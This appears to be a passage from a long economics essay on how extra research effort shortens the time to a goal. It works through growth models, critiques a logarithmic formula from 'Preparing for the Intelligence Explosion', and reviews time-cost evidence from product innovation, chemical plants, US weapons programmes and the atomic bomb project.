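λ hardly affects the middle column but makes a large difference to the last one. A historian who compared two growing fields, one always ten times the size of the other, could learn how far ahead the larger one was and still know very little about λ. A sudden change in funding is far more informative.

Growth also lowers the elasticity that anyone would calculate from the dates. At λ = 0.5 and constant effort, a tenfold increase would cut 20 years to 6.3. In the growing field it leaves 8.9, because growth would have supplied some of the extra effort anyway. Dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the tenfold increase gives an apparent elasticity of 0.35 for the midway programme and 0.13 for the field that was always larger. For a small permanent increase in effort, the exact expression is

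ε = (1 − e^(−λgT)) / (gT)

This elasticity is always below both λ and 1/(gT). For a goal 80 years from the start and growth of 11% a year, it can't exceed 0.114 even if λ is 1. Success still depends on the running total of L^λ, so the low elasticity doesn't justify counting calendar years instead. It means only that a modest increase in effort in a fast-growing field is soon small compared with the growth that was coming anyway.

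### An elasticity that shrinks as effort grows

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a formula between a constant λ and a fixed serial part. The paper argues that AI systems able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and its main calculation uses λ = 0.75. In its conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold over ten years, which yields more than 300 years of progress at recent rates. A footnote then allows for experiments that must run one after another. It assumes that a growing workforce takes the most divisible tasks first, so that each additional researcher finds less to do in parallel, and it replaces the power law with a logarithm:

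g_A = θ ln(L)

Here g_A is the proportional growth rate of technology, (dA/dt)/A, L is again research effort, and θ is a constant. The elasticity of g_A with respect to effort is 1/ln(L). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* chooses the units of L so that this elasticity is 3/4 today, which makes ln(L) equal to 4/3. With technology growing at 1.5% a year, θ is about 0.011. Multiplying effort by ten million adds 16.1 to ln(L), which raises g_A to 0.196, or 19.6% a year.

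Since g_A does not depend on A, the time to reach a fixed target is inversely proportional to g_A, and ε is also 1/ln(L). The table compares the two formulas.

| Increase in effort | Speed of research, constant elasticity of 3/4 | Speed of research, logarithm | ε at the new level, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 0.49 |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times | 0.28 |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times | 0.17 |
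| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times | 0.06 |

Both formulas start with the same elasticity, but at ten million times the effort, their predicted speed-ups differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The paper needs a tenfold speed-up, and it concedes that the logarithmic formula's thirteenfold is too close to that for its case to remain clear, especially once new ideas also become harder to find, which the formula ignores.

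The logarithm has no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed, about 1.7 times today's, so a 20-year project would take 7.3 years with ten times the effort and 1.5 years with ten million times. Under the same formula, progress falls to zero when effort is about a quarter of today's and becomes negative below that. Yet the paper also cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The formula can't describe that history, so it can only be used to extrapolate upwards from the present, where no data exist to check it.

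### Whether serial steps set a hard limit

If S is fixed, the project can never take less than S years, and all that remains is to measure S. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons to doubt that serial experiments would slow research so severely. Fast fields could raise the average rate of progress even if slow ones stood still. Simulations could replace some physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. With labour to spare, researchers could also design each experiment much more carefully and run more of them in parallel.

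The argument about averages does not apply to a single goal. If a drug needs a two-year trial, it still has to wait for that trial however fast mathematics advances. The other arguments do apply to single goals, but their strength depends on why one step has to wait for another.

Rules cause some delays. In the United States, the meeting to consider emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this may have been because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Changing the rule could have shortened that wait, but adding more scientists would not have.

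Other steps must wait for information from earlier ones. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, which determine the next experiment. A laboratory that runs one experiment at a time needs ten periods for a chain of ten. With three experiments per period, it can run the first together with both possible successors, discard the one it does not need, and complete two steps at once. Seven experiments per period cover three steps, and in general 2^k − 1 experiments cover k steps. Halving the time takes three times the effort per period, which gives an ε of 0.63, while completing all ten steps in one period takes 1,023 experiments and gives an average ε of 0.33. More effort can therefore shorten the chain, but in this example the speed of research grows only with the logarithm of effort, much as it does in the declining-elasticity formula. Real experiments usually have more than two possible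 results, so shortening the chain takes even more effort.

This trick fails when a step needs the physical product of the one before, or when there are too many possible results to prepare for. In those cases, engineers can still start the later step early, using provisional information. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a mould made to the current specification, which the factory has to revise or remake if the design changes. Whether starting early is worthwhile depends on how much the earlier step is still changing and how much work each change causes in the later one. In the models summarised in *Time-Cost Trade-Offs in Resource-Constraint Project Scheduling Problems with Overlapping Modes* (2011), the probability of rework depends on how long the steps overlap.

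To see how this affects the elasticity, suppose one team needs four years for the first step and a second team then needs six years for the next. If the second team starts k years early, it must do 0.2 × k² extra years of work.

| Overlap (years) | Rework (years) | Duration (years) | Total work (team-years) | ε compared with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 0.81 |
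| 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 0.23 |

The first year of overlap adds little rework. Beyond two and a half years, the rework takes longer than the early start saves, so further overlap makes the project both slower and more expensive. Overlap therefore lets extra effort shorten a project that had an ε of zero when strictly sequential, but only to a minimum of 8.75 years. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, which applies such reasoning to electronic pagers and car doors, warns that careless overlapping can also make the product worse. *Time-cost trade-offs in overlapped product development* (2000) notes that overlapping typically needs additional resources.

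Overlapping steps and adding staff also affect each other. If more people cut the first step in the table from four years to two, the steps can overlap by at most two years, so the best overlap of two and a half years is no longer possible. *Concurrent crashing and overlapping in product development* finds that managers have to plan the two together.

Both models are harder to apply when steps have to be repeated. The critical path method assumes that each job is finished before the next begins and never has to be redone. *The cost of speed* points out that product development is iterative, and that speeding up or overlapping tasks has different effects on time and cost when work can return to an earlier stage. If each pass through a one-year test has a one-in-three chance of sending the design back, the project needs 1.5 passes on average. A designer can reduce that number by making fewer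 mistakes, but a tester can't reduce it by working faster. Suppose the five serial years in the project above are five rounds of one-year experiments, and better design reduces them to three. Tenfold effort then finishes the project in 5.5 years instead of 7.5.

A minimum duration therefore depends on how the work is done, and an estimate of it depends on which alternatives the estimator considered. Kelley and Walker listed new equipment, different methods and a longer working week as ways to speed up a job. But DuPont had authorised only a 40-hour week for the chemical plant, so its engineers based each crash duration on the largest reasonable crew working those hours. A second shift would have given the same jobs a different minimum.

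## Managers' estimates of what it costs to finish sooner

DuPont's engineers estimated a normal and a crash duration for every job in a plant. Economists have similarly asked managers what it would have cost to finish whole projects earlier or later. The answers give a time–cost curve for a project of fixed difficulty.

### Twenty-nine product innovations

In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) wrote that outside a few areas there was "little or no information" on what it costs to bring a new product to market, how long it takes, or how much extra spending shortens that time. They collected managers' estimates for 29 new products in chemicals, electrical equipment and machinery, and fitted a time–cost curve to each. The median cost–time elasticity, η, was 1.75 for projects that took less than 130% of their minimum duration.

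An η of 1.75 converts to an effort elasticity of ε = 1/(1 + η) = 0.36. If η stays at 1.75, finishing 10% sooner raises the project's total cost by 20% and its spending per year by 34%.

The 130% limit matters because η depends heavily on how close a project is to its minimum duration. One formula for a curve with both a minimum duration, α, and a minimum cost, V, is

C = V × exp[φ / (T/α − 1)]

where C is total cost, T is duration, and φ determines how steeply cost rises as the project speeds up. As T falls towards α, cost rises without limit. As T grows, cost falls towards V. Differentiating gives the elasticity:

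η = φ × (T/α) / (T/α − 1)²

If a project on this curve has an η of 1.75 when it takes 130% of its minimum duration, then φ is 0.12, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Duration as a share of the minimum | η | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 13.3 | 0.07 |
| 130% | 1.75 | 0.36 |
| 150% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 200% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

On this curve, ε is 0.36 for a hurried project and 0.80 for the same project at a more relaxed pace. A forecaster who uses the median of 1.75 therefore assumes that the field is already working almost as fast as it can. The forecaster can't check this assumption for a goal that may be decades away, because nobody knows the minimum duration.

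Firms also choose where on the curve to work. Suppose a project costs $6 million, takes 30 months and has an η of 1.75. Finishing one month sooner cuts the time by 3.3% and adds about $350,000 to the cost. A firm that would earn more than that from launching a month earlier should speed up further, which moves it to a steeper part of the curve. The measured η therefore partly reflects how much a firm gains by being early. A companion chapter by Mansfield and his co-authors, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, uses the curves to calculate the duration that would have maximized each project's expected profit if the managers' estimates were right, and compares it with the actual duration.

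### Five durations for each of twenty plants

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), David Teece applied the method to the twenty overseas plants. For each project he had the actual time and cost, along with estimates of the cost of finishing in 50%, 90%, 110% and 200% of that time. He fitted a curve with a minimum time and a minimum cost to these five points and calculated an elasticity from it.

An invented project shows what such a curve implies. It took 24 months, its minimum duration is 6 months, its minimum cost is $4 million, and φ is 2.7. The formula above then gives these figures for the five durations:

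| Duration | Total cost | Spending per year | η | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $59.5 million | $59.5 million | 5.40 | 0.16 |
| 21.6 months | $11.3 million | $6.3 million | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| 24 months (actual) | $9.8 million | $4.9 million | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 26.4 months | $8.8 million | $4.0 million | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| 48 months | $5.9 million | $1.5 million | 0.44 | 0.69 |

At the actual schedule, 1% more spending per year shortens the project by 0.45% (ε = 0.45). Halving the duration from 24 months to 12 multiplies the total cost by six, whereas the factor would be 2.3 if η were constant at 1.2. Over that whole reduction, ε is 0.28.

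In Teece's sample, 15 of the 20 elasticities were above 1, so ε was below 0.5 in three-quarters of the projects. If these were a random sample of such projects, the true share could be from about 51% to 91%, so the sample barely supports even the claim that most such projects have an ε below 0.5.

Teece found higher elasticities for new technologies, large projects and large firms. He noted some similarities with the factors that affect the trade-off between time and cost in product innovation. With a new technology, engineers have no earlier plant to copy, so if they order equipment before the design is settled to save time, they are more likely to have to replace it. A large project has more parts that must fit together, so a late change to one disrupts more of the others.

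The result for large firms is harder to interpret. Large firms may run the large projects, and twenty cases are too few to reliably separate the effect of firm size from that of project size. Large firms may also earn more from each month of early production. They would then choose to work closer to the minimum duration, and their η would be higher even if their engineers faced the same curve as those at other firms.

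Graves (1989) reviewed the literature in *The time-cost tradeoff in research and development* and reported that η is commonly between 1 and 2, which corresponds to ε between 0.5 and 0.33. To finish 10% sooner, a firm would have to raise its yearly spending by 23% if η is 1 and by 37% if η is 2.

### What happens when the projects differ

These elasticities come from asking managers about the same project at several speeds. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) shows how much the answer changes when different projects are compared instead. Lichtenberg used a US Defense Department database of thousands of projects that military contractors had chosen and run themselves since the late 1970s. The database recorded effort in years of professional work, so rising wages don't distort the measure.

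Among basic research projects, those that lasted 1% longer used 1.27% more work in total, so they also had about 0.27% more people per year. A forecaster who mistook this relationship for a time–cost curve would get an η of −1.27 and an ε of −3.7, meaning that 1% more researchers would lengthen the time to success by 3.7%. Among development projects, total work rose by less than 1% for each 1% of extra duration, and the same mistake would give an ε above 1. Neither is a believable estimate of the effect of staffing. The basic research figure more likely reflects differences in difficulty between projects.

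International comparisons have the same weakness. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, surveyed 50 Japanese and 75 American firms about the time and cost of developing new products and processes. The American firms estimated that innovation took 6% longer and cost 10% more in the United States than in Japan. The Japanese firms put the differences at 18% and 23%. By either estimate, American firms spent roughly 4% more per year but took longer to finish.

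Mansfield traced the Japanese lead to products based on technology from outside the firm. In a separate sample of 30 matched pairs of firms, the Japanese companies developed such products in about 25% less time and for about 50% less money than products based on their own technology, so they spent about a third less per year on the products they finished sooner. American firms' time and costs were almost the same for both kinds of product. For products based on internal technology, Japanese and American firms did not differ significantly in time or cost.

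In industrial robots, Japanese firms were 20% to 30% faster than American ones and used about 10% fewer resources. They therefore used 13% to 29% more resources per year, which gives an apparent ε of 1.4 to 1.9. Japanese firms probably had a better trade-off between time and cost, partly because they tended to run stages of the work in parallel and their departments communicated more closely. None of these comparisons measures what either country's firms would have gained by spending more.

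### How accurate the estimates need to be

Managers know what their project cost at the speed they chose, but they have to imagine what it would have cost at other speeds. Some errors don't affect the estimate of the elasticity, η, because it depends only on percentage changes. For example, a manager who understates every cost by half still reports the right η.

Errors that grow as the schedule shortens are more serious. In the invented project, finishing 10% sooner raises the cost by about 15%, so ε averages 0.43 over that interval. If the manager guesses 10% instead, ε is 0.53, and if she guesses 20%, it is 0.37. Errors of five percentage points in either direction therefore produce values of ε that span most of the range Graves reported. A manager who forgets how much work a team has to redo when it rushes a design will underestimate the cost and overestimate ε.

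No published test compares these answers with results from the same project run at another speed, since firms build each plant once. Evidence from related forecasts is mixed at best. Mansfield and colleagues cited RAND Corporation studies from the late 1950s that found substantial errors in estimates, made before development began, of what military equipment would cost to produce. Lichtenberg found that contractors planned, on average, about 14% more work for the coming year than they then did. Their forecasts of completion dates were least reliable for basic research and most reliable for development.

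Executives also disagree about things they have not seen themselves. In electrical equipment, American firms in Mansfield's survey thought that innovation took 3% longer in the United States than in Japan, while Japanese firms put the difference at 42%. For instruments, the figures were zero and 38%. Firms had fairly precise data on their own projects but sometimes had to rely on their best judgement about their rivals. Different firms may have had different rivals in mind, but the gap is still large compared with the accuracy needed to estimate η.

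A manager describing a faster version of her own project has better information than an executive describing a foreign competitor, at least for small changes to the schedule.

### Products and plants that managers knew were possible

Firms knew they could make all the products and plants in these studies, at least by the time the managers described them. The managers could therefore think of a definite list of tasks and estimate what hurrying them would cost. In open-ended research, much of the time goes into finding out which tasks are needed.

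Mansfield's figures in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* suggest how much this knowledge is worth. For 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, he and his colleagues compared the innovator's time and cost with those of a firm that copied the product legally. Imitators had appeared for 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated the time and cost of copying. On average, imitation took about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its cost.

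An innovator with an η of 1.75 would have to spend 87% more than its original budget to finish in 70% of the time. The typical imitator took 70% of the innovator's time and spent 35% less than the innovator. Imitators knew the product was possible, and they could also examine it. For about one product in seven, though, copying cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had technical know-how that its rivals lacked.

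Much of the cost measured in studies of product innovation is for work other than research. Mansfield found that, for new products introduced in 1985, American firms spent 18% of the total cost on applied research, 25% on specifications and prototypes, and the remaining 57% on tooling, factories, and preparations for manufacturing and marketing. Japanese firms spent 62% on this last group. Mansfield and colleagues also measured the time and cost of getting a product to market, so their η depends partly on how quickly a firm can equip a factory or train a sales force. The elasticity for a research laboratory may be quite different.

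Suppose researchers expect to spend 30 years finding a workable method and then 6 years turning it into a finished system. Managers' estimates are evidence about the last 6 years, so let ε be 0.36 for that stage. If the search has an ε of 0.95, as it might when many independent approaches each have a small chance of success, doubling the effort cuts the total time from 36 years to about 20, and the overall ε is 0.83. If the search instead depends on a long chain of experiments and has an ε of only 0.2, doubling the effort cuts the total to about 31 years, and the overall ε is 0.23. The managers' estimates would be the same in both cases, because they describe only the final stage.

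Teece's result for new technologies gives some reason to expect a lower ε when the work is unfamiliar. But even in his first-time projects, firms were installing technology that already worked. For research on a goal that nobody has shown to be reachable, 0.33 to 0.5 is a reasonable starting guess for the engineering that follows a discovery, but weak evidence about how long the discovery itself will take.

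## Schedules and spending in weapons programmes

Weapons programmes are closer to open-ended research than plant construction is. Engineers who start on a new fighter or missile often don't know which design will work, while managers who estimate the cost of building a plant faster already know how to build one. Economists also had practical reasons to study weapons programmes first. A single programme could cost so much that governments wanted to know how much more they would pay to finish it sooner, and war or the threat of it gave many programmes urgent deadlines.

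Major US weapons programmes pass through formal milestones, including approval of full-scale development and approval of production. Since about 1969, the Defense Department has regularly reported to Congress how each programme's latest costs and dates compare with its original plan. Before then, researchers had to assemble the figures themselves. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) drew on about fifty RAND Corporation case studies of military projects and reported that finding the development cost alone could take months.

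The time to success is also hard to define when a programme's goal changes along the way. A programme can finish on time because its managers accepted a less capable weapon, or late because they asked for a better one. Of six fighter planes that RAND studied, four ended up with a different engine from the one planned, and three had a different operational role. Of 24 weapon systems, only three kept the engine first chosen for them.

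### Three ways to buy time

In a 1962 book, the economists M. J. Peck and F. M. Scherer drew a curve that relates the time needed to develop a weapon to the cost. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalled that they first heard the idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories. They described three ways to finish sooner:

- Put more skilled people on the work, although each addition saves less time than the one before.
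- Overlap the steps, starting a later test before an earlier one has yielded all its useful information.
- Pursue several approaches at once, so that at least one is likely to succeed early.

All three usually raise the total cost. Peck and Scherer advised sponsors to keep spending to shorten the schedule until saving another month would cost more than the military value of having the weapon a month earlier.

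Stretching a programme out too long raises its total cost, because it pays overheads for more years. Suppose a programme spends $20 million a year on offices and test ranges however fast it works, and the rest of its cost is $500 million divided by its duration in years. Finishing in eight years costs $222.5 million, finishing in five costs $200 million, and finishing in two and a half costs $250 million. The effort elasticity ε is 1.3 between eight years and five, where finishing sooner lowers the total cost, and 0.76 between five years and two and a half, where it raises the total.

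General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that there was no trade-off between time and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he had overheads in mind. Schriever may have been right about programmes on the slow part of the curve, but that wouldn't make him right about programmes already moving quickly.

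Peck and Scherer also compared real programmes and found a correlation of 0.57 between schedule slippage and cost overruns, as reported in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes* (Williamson, 2014). Programmes that ran late tended to cost more than planned, which is compatible with a time–cost curve on which taking longer usually costs less. Suppose a sponsor plans to spend $100 million a year for five years, but an unexpected technical problem stretches the work to seven years at the same yearly spending. The programme is 40% late and 40% over budget. If every programme kept to its planned yearly spending, percentage overruns and delays would match perfectly, and the data would contain no information about the effect of higher spending.

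Defence studies therefore need to be sorted by the question they address. A forecaster wants to know how much sooner a weapon would be ready if its developers had more money every year. Many studies instead examine whether starting production before testing ends causes problems, or what happens when a government cuts a programme's budget.

### Why late programmes don't reveal the effect of funding

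Williamson used a 1994 RAND data set of 244 American programmes, but 136 lacked the dates needed to calculate a delay. Of the other 108, about 60% took longer than planned, 32% finished on schedule and 8% finished early. The average programme took 18% longer than planned and the median one 8% longer.

These percentages depend on how much time the plan allowed as well as how long the work took. An army anti-tank shell called Copperhead entered service 41 months late, a delay equal to 84% of its planned development time. The plan must have allowed about 49 months, and the work took about 90. If a cautious programme would have taken 100 months, the rushed one still saved ten, even though it appears in the statistics as a serious failure. Planners also have an incentive to be optimistic, since low estimates help a programme win approval.

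Drezner and Smith (1990), in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, looked for the factors that control the pace of programmes. They found no strong association among the length of the plan, the factors that shaped it and the schedule outcome, and inferred that programmes with fairly short plans can sometimes keep to them. Williamson quotes their finding that cost growth and delay were unrelated in their data, which conflicts with Peck and Scherer's correlation of 0.57. Neither result measures ε, because both compare programmes with their own plans rather than with the same programme on a different budget.

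CSIS, a research institute in Washington, compared more than 200 defence programmes and subprogrammes around 2020, measuring the time from programme start to first operational use. It concluded that programmes were no slower than in the past and that their speed goals did not depend on swings in the defence budget.

That would imply an ε of zero only if bigger budgets gave each programme more money for development. Bigger budgets often pay for more programmes or more expensive weapons instead. Hale (1987), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), reported that funds for buying weapons were 73% higher after inflation in 1983–1987 than in the previous five years. Spending on aircraft rose by 77%, but the number of aircraft bought rose by only 17%. Comparing total budgets with development times therefore doesn't give the elasticity either. Estimating it would require data on each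 programme's yearly development spending, and differences in that spending that were unrelated to how difficult the weapon was to develop.

### What the Norden–Rayleigh curve leaves open

Analysts have a standard description of how development spending changes over a programme's life, the Norden–Rayleigh curve, which Peter Norden used to describe engineering projects at IBM. On this curve, staffing starts low, rises to a peak while engineers work on many problems at once, and then declines slowly as they finish testing and corrections.

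Let K be the total effort a project will use and E the effort used by time t. The curve follows from assuming that effort per year is proportional both to the work remaining and to the time since the project began:

dE/dt = 2at × (K − E)

The constant a sets the pace. Solving the equation gives

E = K × (1 − e^(−at²))

Effort per year peaks at t = 1/√(2a), when the project has used 39% of its total effort. If the project ends once it has used 97%, the peak comes 38% of the way through its schedule. A project that uses 1,000 engineer-years over ten years would therefore peak at about 161 engineers shortly before the end of the fourth year.

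Suppose the sponsor doubles the staff at every stage. If ε is 1, the project takes five years and still uses 1,000 engineer-years. If ε is 0.5, it takes 7.1 years and uses 1,414, and if ε is 0, it takes ten years and uses 2,000. Each outcome fits a Norden–Rayleigh curve exactly, with a peak staff of about 321. The value of ε depends on how K changes when a changes, which the equation does not restrict.

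Treating the curve as causal can even give the wrong sign for the effect of spending on duration. If spending peaks after four years, the curve predicts that the project will end after about 10.6 years. If Congress instead freezes the budget after two years, spending stops rising then, and the same rule predicts an end after 5.3 years. The freeze would appear to halve the project's duration, though a freeze more likely lengthens the project.

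### Starting production before testing ends

Overlap is easier to find in programme records than extra staff. The Defense Department calls it concurrency when production starts before development has finished. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, written for the CBO, Glass (1988) analysed concurrency in 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development during the 1970s. Weapons undergo initial operational testing in the field under realistic conditions, and Glass measured concurrency as the share of this testing period remaining when the department approved production. If testing was due to last 12 months and approval came after three, concurrency was 75%.

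Glass compared concurrency with two outcomes. One was the latest cost per weapon as a percentage of the original estimate, excluding changes due to the economy or the quantity ordered. The other was the delay as a percentage of the planned time from the start of full-scale development to first operational use.

| Concurrency | Programmes | Average concurrency | Average unit cost, as a share of the estimate | Average delay |
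|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | about 50% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38. For delay, Glass reported a correlation of 0.12, but the figures for his 14 programmes give −0.12, so programmes with more concurrency tended to have slightly shorter delays. The sample is too small to determine the sign. If the 14 programmes were a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4.

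Programmes that began production early had mixed results. The department approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the programme met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases. The Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns, but testing raised doubts about their effectiveness, and the programme ended in 1985. Klein's account of airborne radar suggests why early production is risky. In ten of twelve programmes, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. A factory that starts production at the time of that test may have to rebuild much of what it makes.

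Other studies found little connection between overlap and programme outcomes. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, reviewed 62 programmes from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between concurrency and whether programmes met their cost, schedule or performance goals. CNA, a research organisation that studied Navy programmes, measured the overlap between development and procurement funding. Neither the planned nor the actual overlap predicted cost growth well, although the results depended on how the analysts defined concurrency.

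Overlap could still save time, because all these studies compare programmes with their plans, and a plan with more overlap normally has an earlier finishing date. If one programme is planned for four years and another for six, and both run 50% late, the first takes six years and the second nine. Glass noted that the Defense Department did not give Congress an alternative plan without overlap, so nobody could calculate how much time the overlap had saved. He suggested that the department prepare such plans for its most urgent concurrent programmes.

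Even with those plans, the time saved would not be enough to calculate ε, because overlap changes the order of the work and brings production spending forward. The calculation would also require the development effort per year under both plans.

### Five routes to an atomic bomb

In 1942, the American atomic bomb project pursued five methods of producing bomb material in parallel. That May, officials expected each to cost about $100 million. Scherer reports that officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges seemed the most promising. The centrifuges proved intractable, and officials cancelled the planned centrifuge plant in November 1942. The other four methods continued into production.

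If officials had backed only the centrifuges, they could have lost most of a year before starting on another method. The record doesn't include the outcome of any one-at-a-time plan, so estimating the average time saved requires assuming how likely each method was to work. The table applies Scherer's 1966 model of equally promising, independent approaches. In the model, trying all five at once takes one period and costs $500 million.

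| Chance that each method works | Expected time, one at a time | Expected cost, one at a time | ε from one at a time to five at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 periods | $336 million | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.9 periods | $194 million | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.2 periods | $125 million | 0.14 |

The same fivefold increase in effort has an ε of 0.75 if the methods are unlikely to work and 0.14 if they will probably work. Four methods lasted into production, which suggests a high chance of success, but the officials didn't know this in 1942. The parallel plan also insured them against the worst case, in which four methods would fail one after another.

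The model leaves out how the methods complemented one another. Engineers combined gaseous diffusion with electromagnetic separation to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, so the second method added to the output of the first. The project also produced both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, and the United States dropped one of each. The elasticities in the table don't include the value of these additional successes.

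The developers of Polaris, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, used the same strategy for individual components. Scherer noted that they tried numerous materials for a light, strong rocket casing and various ways to steer the missile by deflecting its exhaust. Several of the steering methods worked. With hindsight, one well-chosen method might have been enough, although a delay in that one component could have held up the entire missile. Polaris has a reputation for speed, and Glass lists it among the programmes that others had cited as successes for concurrency. Because the programme combined concurrency with parallel approaches, its finishing date can't show how much time either saved.

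### Funding cuts and stretched-out production

When money is short, governments often keep every programme and buy fewer weapons each year. Hale compared planned and actual purchases of 40 types of weapon in 1983–1987. On average, the military bought 84% of the number it had planned. For 21 of the 40 types, the average production rate was below what the military considered the minimum economical rate.

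Slow production is expensive because the factory's fixed costs fall on fewer weapons. Hale reported estimates of how much unit costs would fall if annual purchases rose, and these are detailed enough to give an elasticity. Take the Apache helicopter. Buying 45% more each year would cut the price of each one by 5%, so yearly spending would rise by a factor of 1.45 × 0.95 = 1.38. The time needed to buy a fixed number would fall by a factor of 1.45. Therefore

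ε = ln(1.45) / ln(1.38) = 1.16

The same calculation for other weapons in Hale's testimony gives these results:

| Weapon | Increase in yearly purchases | Fall in unit cost | Increase in yearly spending | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KC-135R tanker (new engines) | 44% | 3% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Apache helicopter | 45% | 5% | 38% | 1.16 |
| Maverick missile | 50% | 12% | 32% | 1.46 |
| Phoenix missile | 50% | 19% | 22% | 2.08 |
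| MX missile | 60% | 29% | 14% | 3.69 |

These estimates came from contractors and the Air Force, which may have wanted larger orders. When the CBO analysed budget data itself, it found a significant effect of production rate on cost in fewer than half of the weapons. If the production rate has no effect on unit cost, ε is exactly 1. GAO auditors found that aircraft generally cost more each when the military bought fewer per year, but that the increase was smaller for some mature programmes, such as the F-16.

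Regression results give a similar figure for slowing down. Williamson quotes a 1989 study by Tyson and colleagues, in which doubling the length of production for the same number of weapons added 7 to 10 percentage points to total cost growth. If a programme consists entirely of production and has no other cost growth, doubling its duration raises its total cost to between 1.07 and 1.10 times the estimate. Yearly spending therefore falls by about 45%, which gives an ε of 1.1 to 1.2.

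An elasticity above 1 is plausible for a factory that already has its tools and a finished design. Two production lines can make twice as many helicopters, and neither has to wait for the other to discover something. Researchers may have to wait for each other's findings, so these values can't be used as estimates of the elasticity of development, let alone of discovery.

Cuts also slow development. *Prolonged cycle times and schedule growth in defense acquisition* (Riposo, Duran and McKernan, 2014) reviewed writing on the subject since the 1960s and listed unstable funding as one of three reasons for delay, but didn't assess whether the claims were correct. Even if a 20% cut delays a weapon by a year, a 20% increase wouldn't necessarily save a year.

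Funding cuts often follow trouble in a programme. By 1987, Congress had approved only 180 of the 3,639 AMRAAM air-to-air missiles that the military had planned to buy over five years. Development was two years late, which explains at least part of the shortfall. An analyst who treated the cut as the cause of the delay would overestimate how much funding speeds up development.

A sudden cut also does damage that extra money would not undo. Contractors told the CBO that stretching out a programme can force them to lay off trained workers and store parts bought in advance, some of which become obsolete before use. A programme whose budget rises has to recruit and train new staff before they can contribute, and it may already be close to its minimum duration.

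Halving a project's staff can change its duration more than doubling it would, even without any disruption. With a tenfold staff, the earlier example of a project with five serial years and 25 divisible ones takes 7.5 years. Halving that staff lengthens the project to 10 years (an ε of 0.42), while doubling it shortens the project to 6.25 years (an ε of 0.26). If the cut also wastes six months while the team reorganises, the apparent elasticity rises to 0.49, nearly twice the value for doubling the staff.

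## Records of completed plants and software projects

Records of completed refineries and software projects show what each project cost and how long it took. They cover hundreds of projects, far more than the twenty plants in Teece's study, and describe schedules that firms actually followed. But each project was completed on only one schedule, so an analyst has to compare different projects to estimate what finishing sooner would have cost.

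### Oil and gas plants that could have been faster and cheaper

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, revisited Teece's question using 459 oil and gas projects, such as refineries and petrochemical plants, from 1997 to 2010. They estimated how each project's cost would have changed if the firm had built it faster.

In Teece's sample, finishing faster cost more, often much more. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found instead that finishing one month sooner would have reduced a project's cost by $6.3 million on average. The cost–time elasticity, η, was negative for about 88% of the projects, meaning that a faster schedule would have lowered their cost, and it would have raised cost for only 12%. They put the unrealised economies of time compression at over 39%, apparently the share of project time that firms could have cut before speed began to add to the cost.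 At that rate, a 36-month project could have taken 22 months. Cutting those 14 months would save less than 14 times $6.3 million, because each month cut saves less as the project approaches its cheapest duration.

These results differ from Teece's partly because the methods differ. The managers in his study described how they would have run the same project at another speed, and probably had a well-run version in mind. Records of finished plants include the effects of idle crews and late deliveries. The curve Teece fitted, in its usual form, also can't describe a plant that would have been cheaper to build faster.

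The minimum duration is harder to estimate from records than from interviews. Teece had five points for each project, but a finished plant provides only one. Suppose a plant took 30 months and follows the curve used earlier for Mansfield's median project. The effort elasticity, ε, is 0.58 if the minimum duration was 20 months and 0.22 if it was 25 months. Construction records don't contain the minimum, so an analyst has to infer it from other plants, which may have been easier or harder to build.

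### Wasted time or hidden difficulty

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida concluded that most firms in the industry use time inefficiently. This is believable up to a point. When Kelley and Walker scheduled DuPont's chemical plant, they found that the company could save two months at no extra cost. If a crew waits three months for pipes, the plant is late and the firm also pays for the idle time.

This explanation is harder to believe for 88% of projects. A plant that opens earlier also starts earning earlier, so these firms would have been giving up both revenue and savings, despite their industry's long experience of building such plants.

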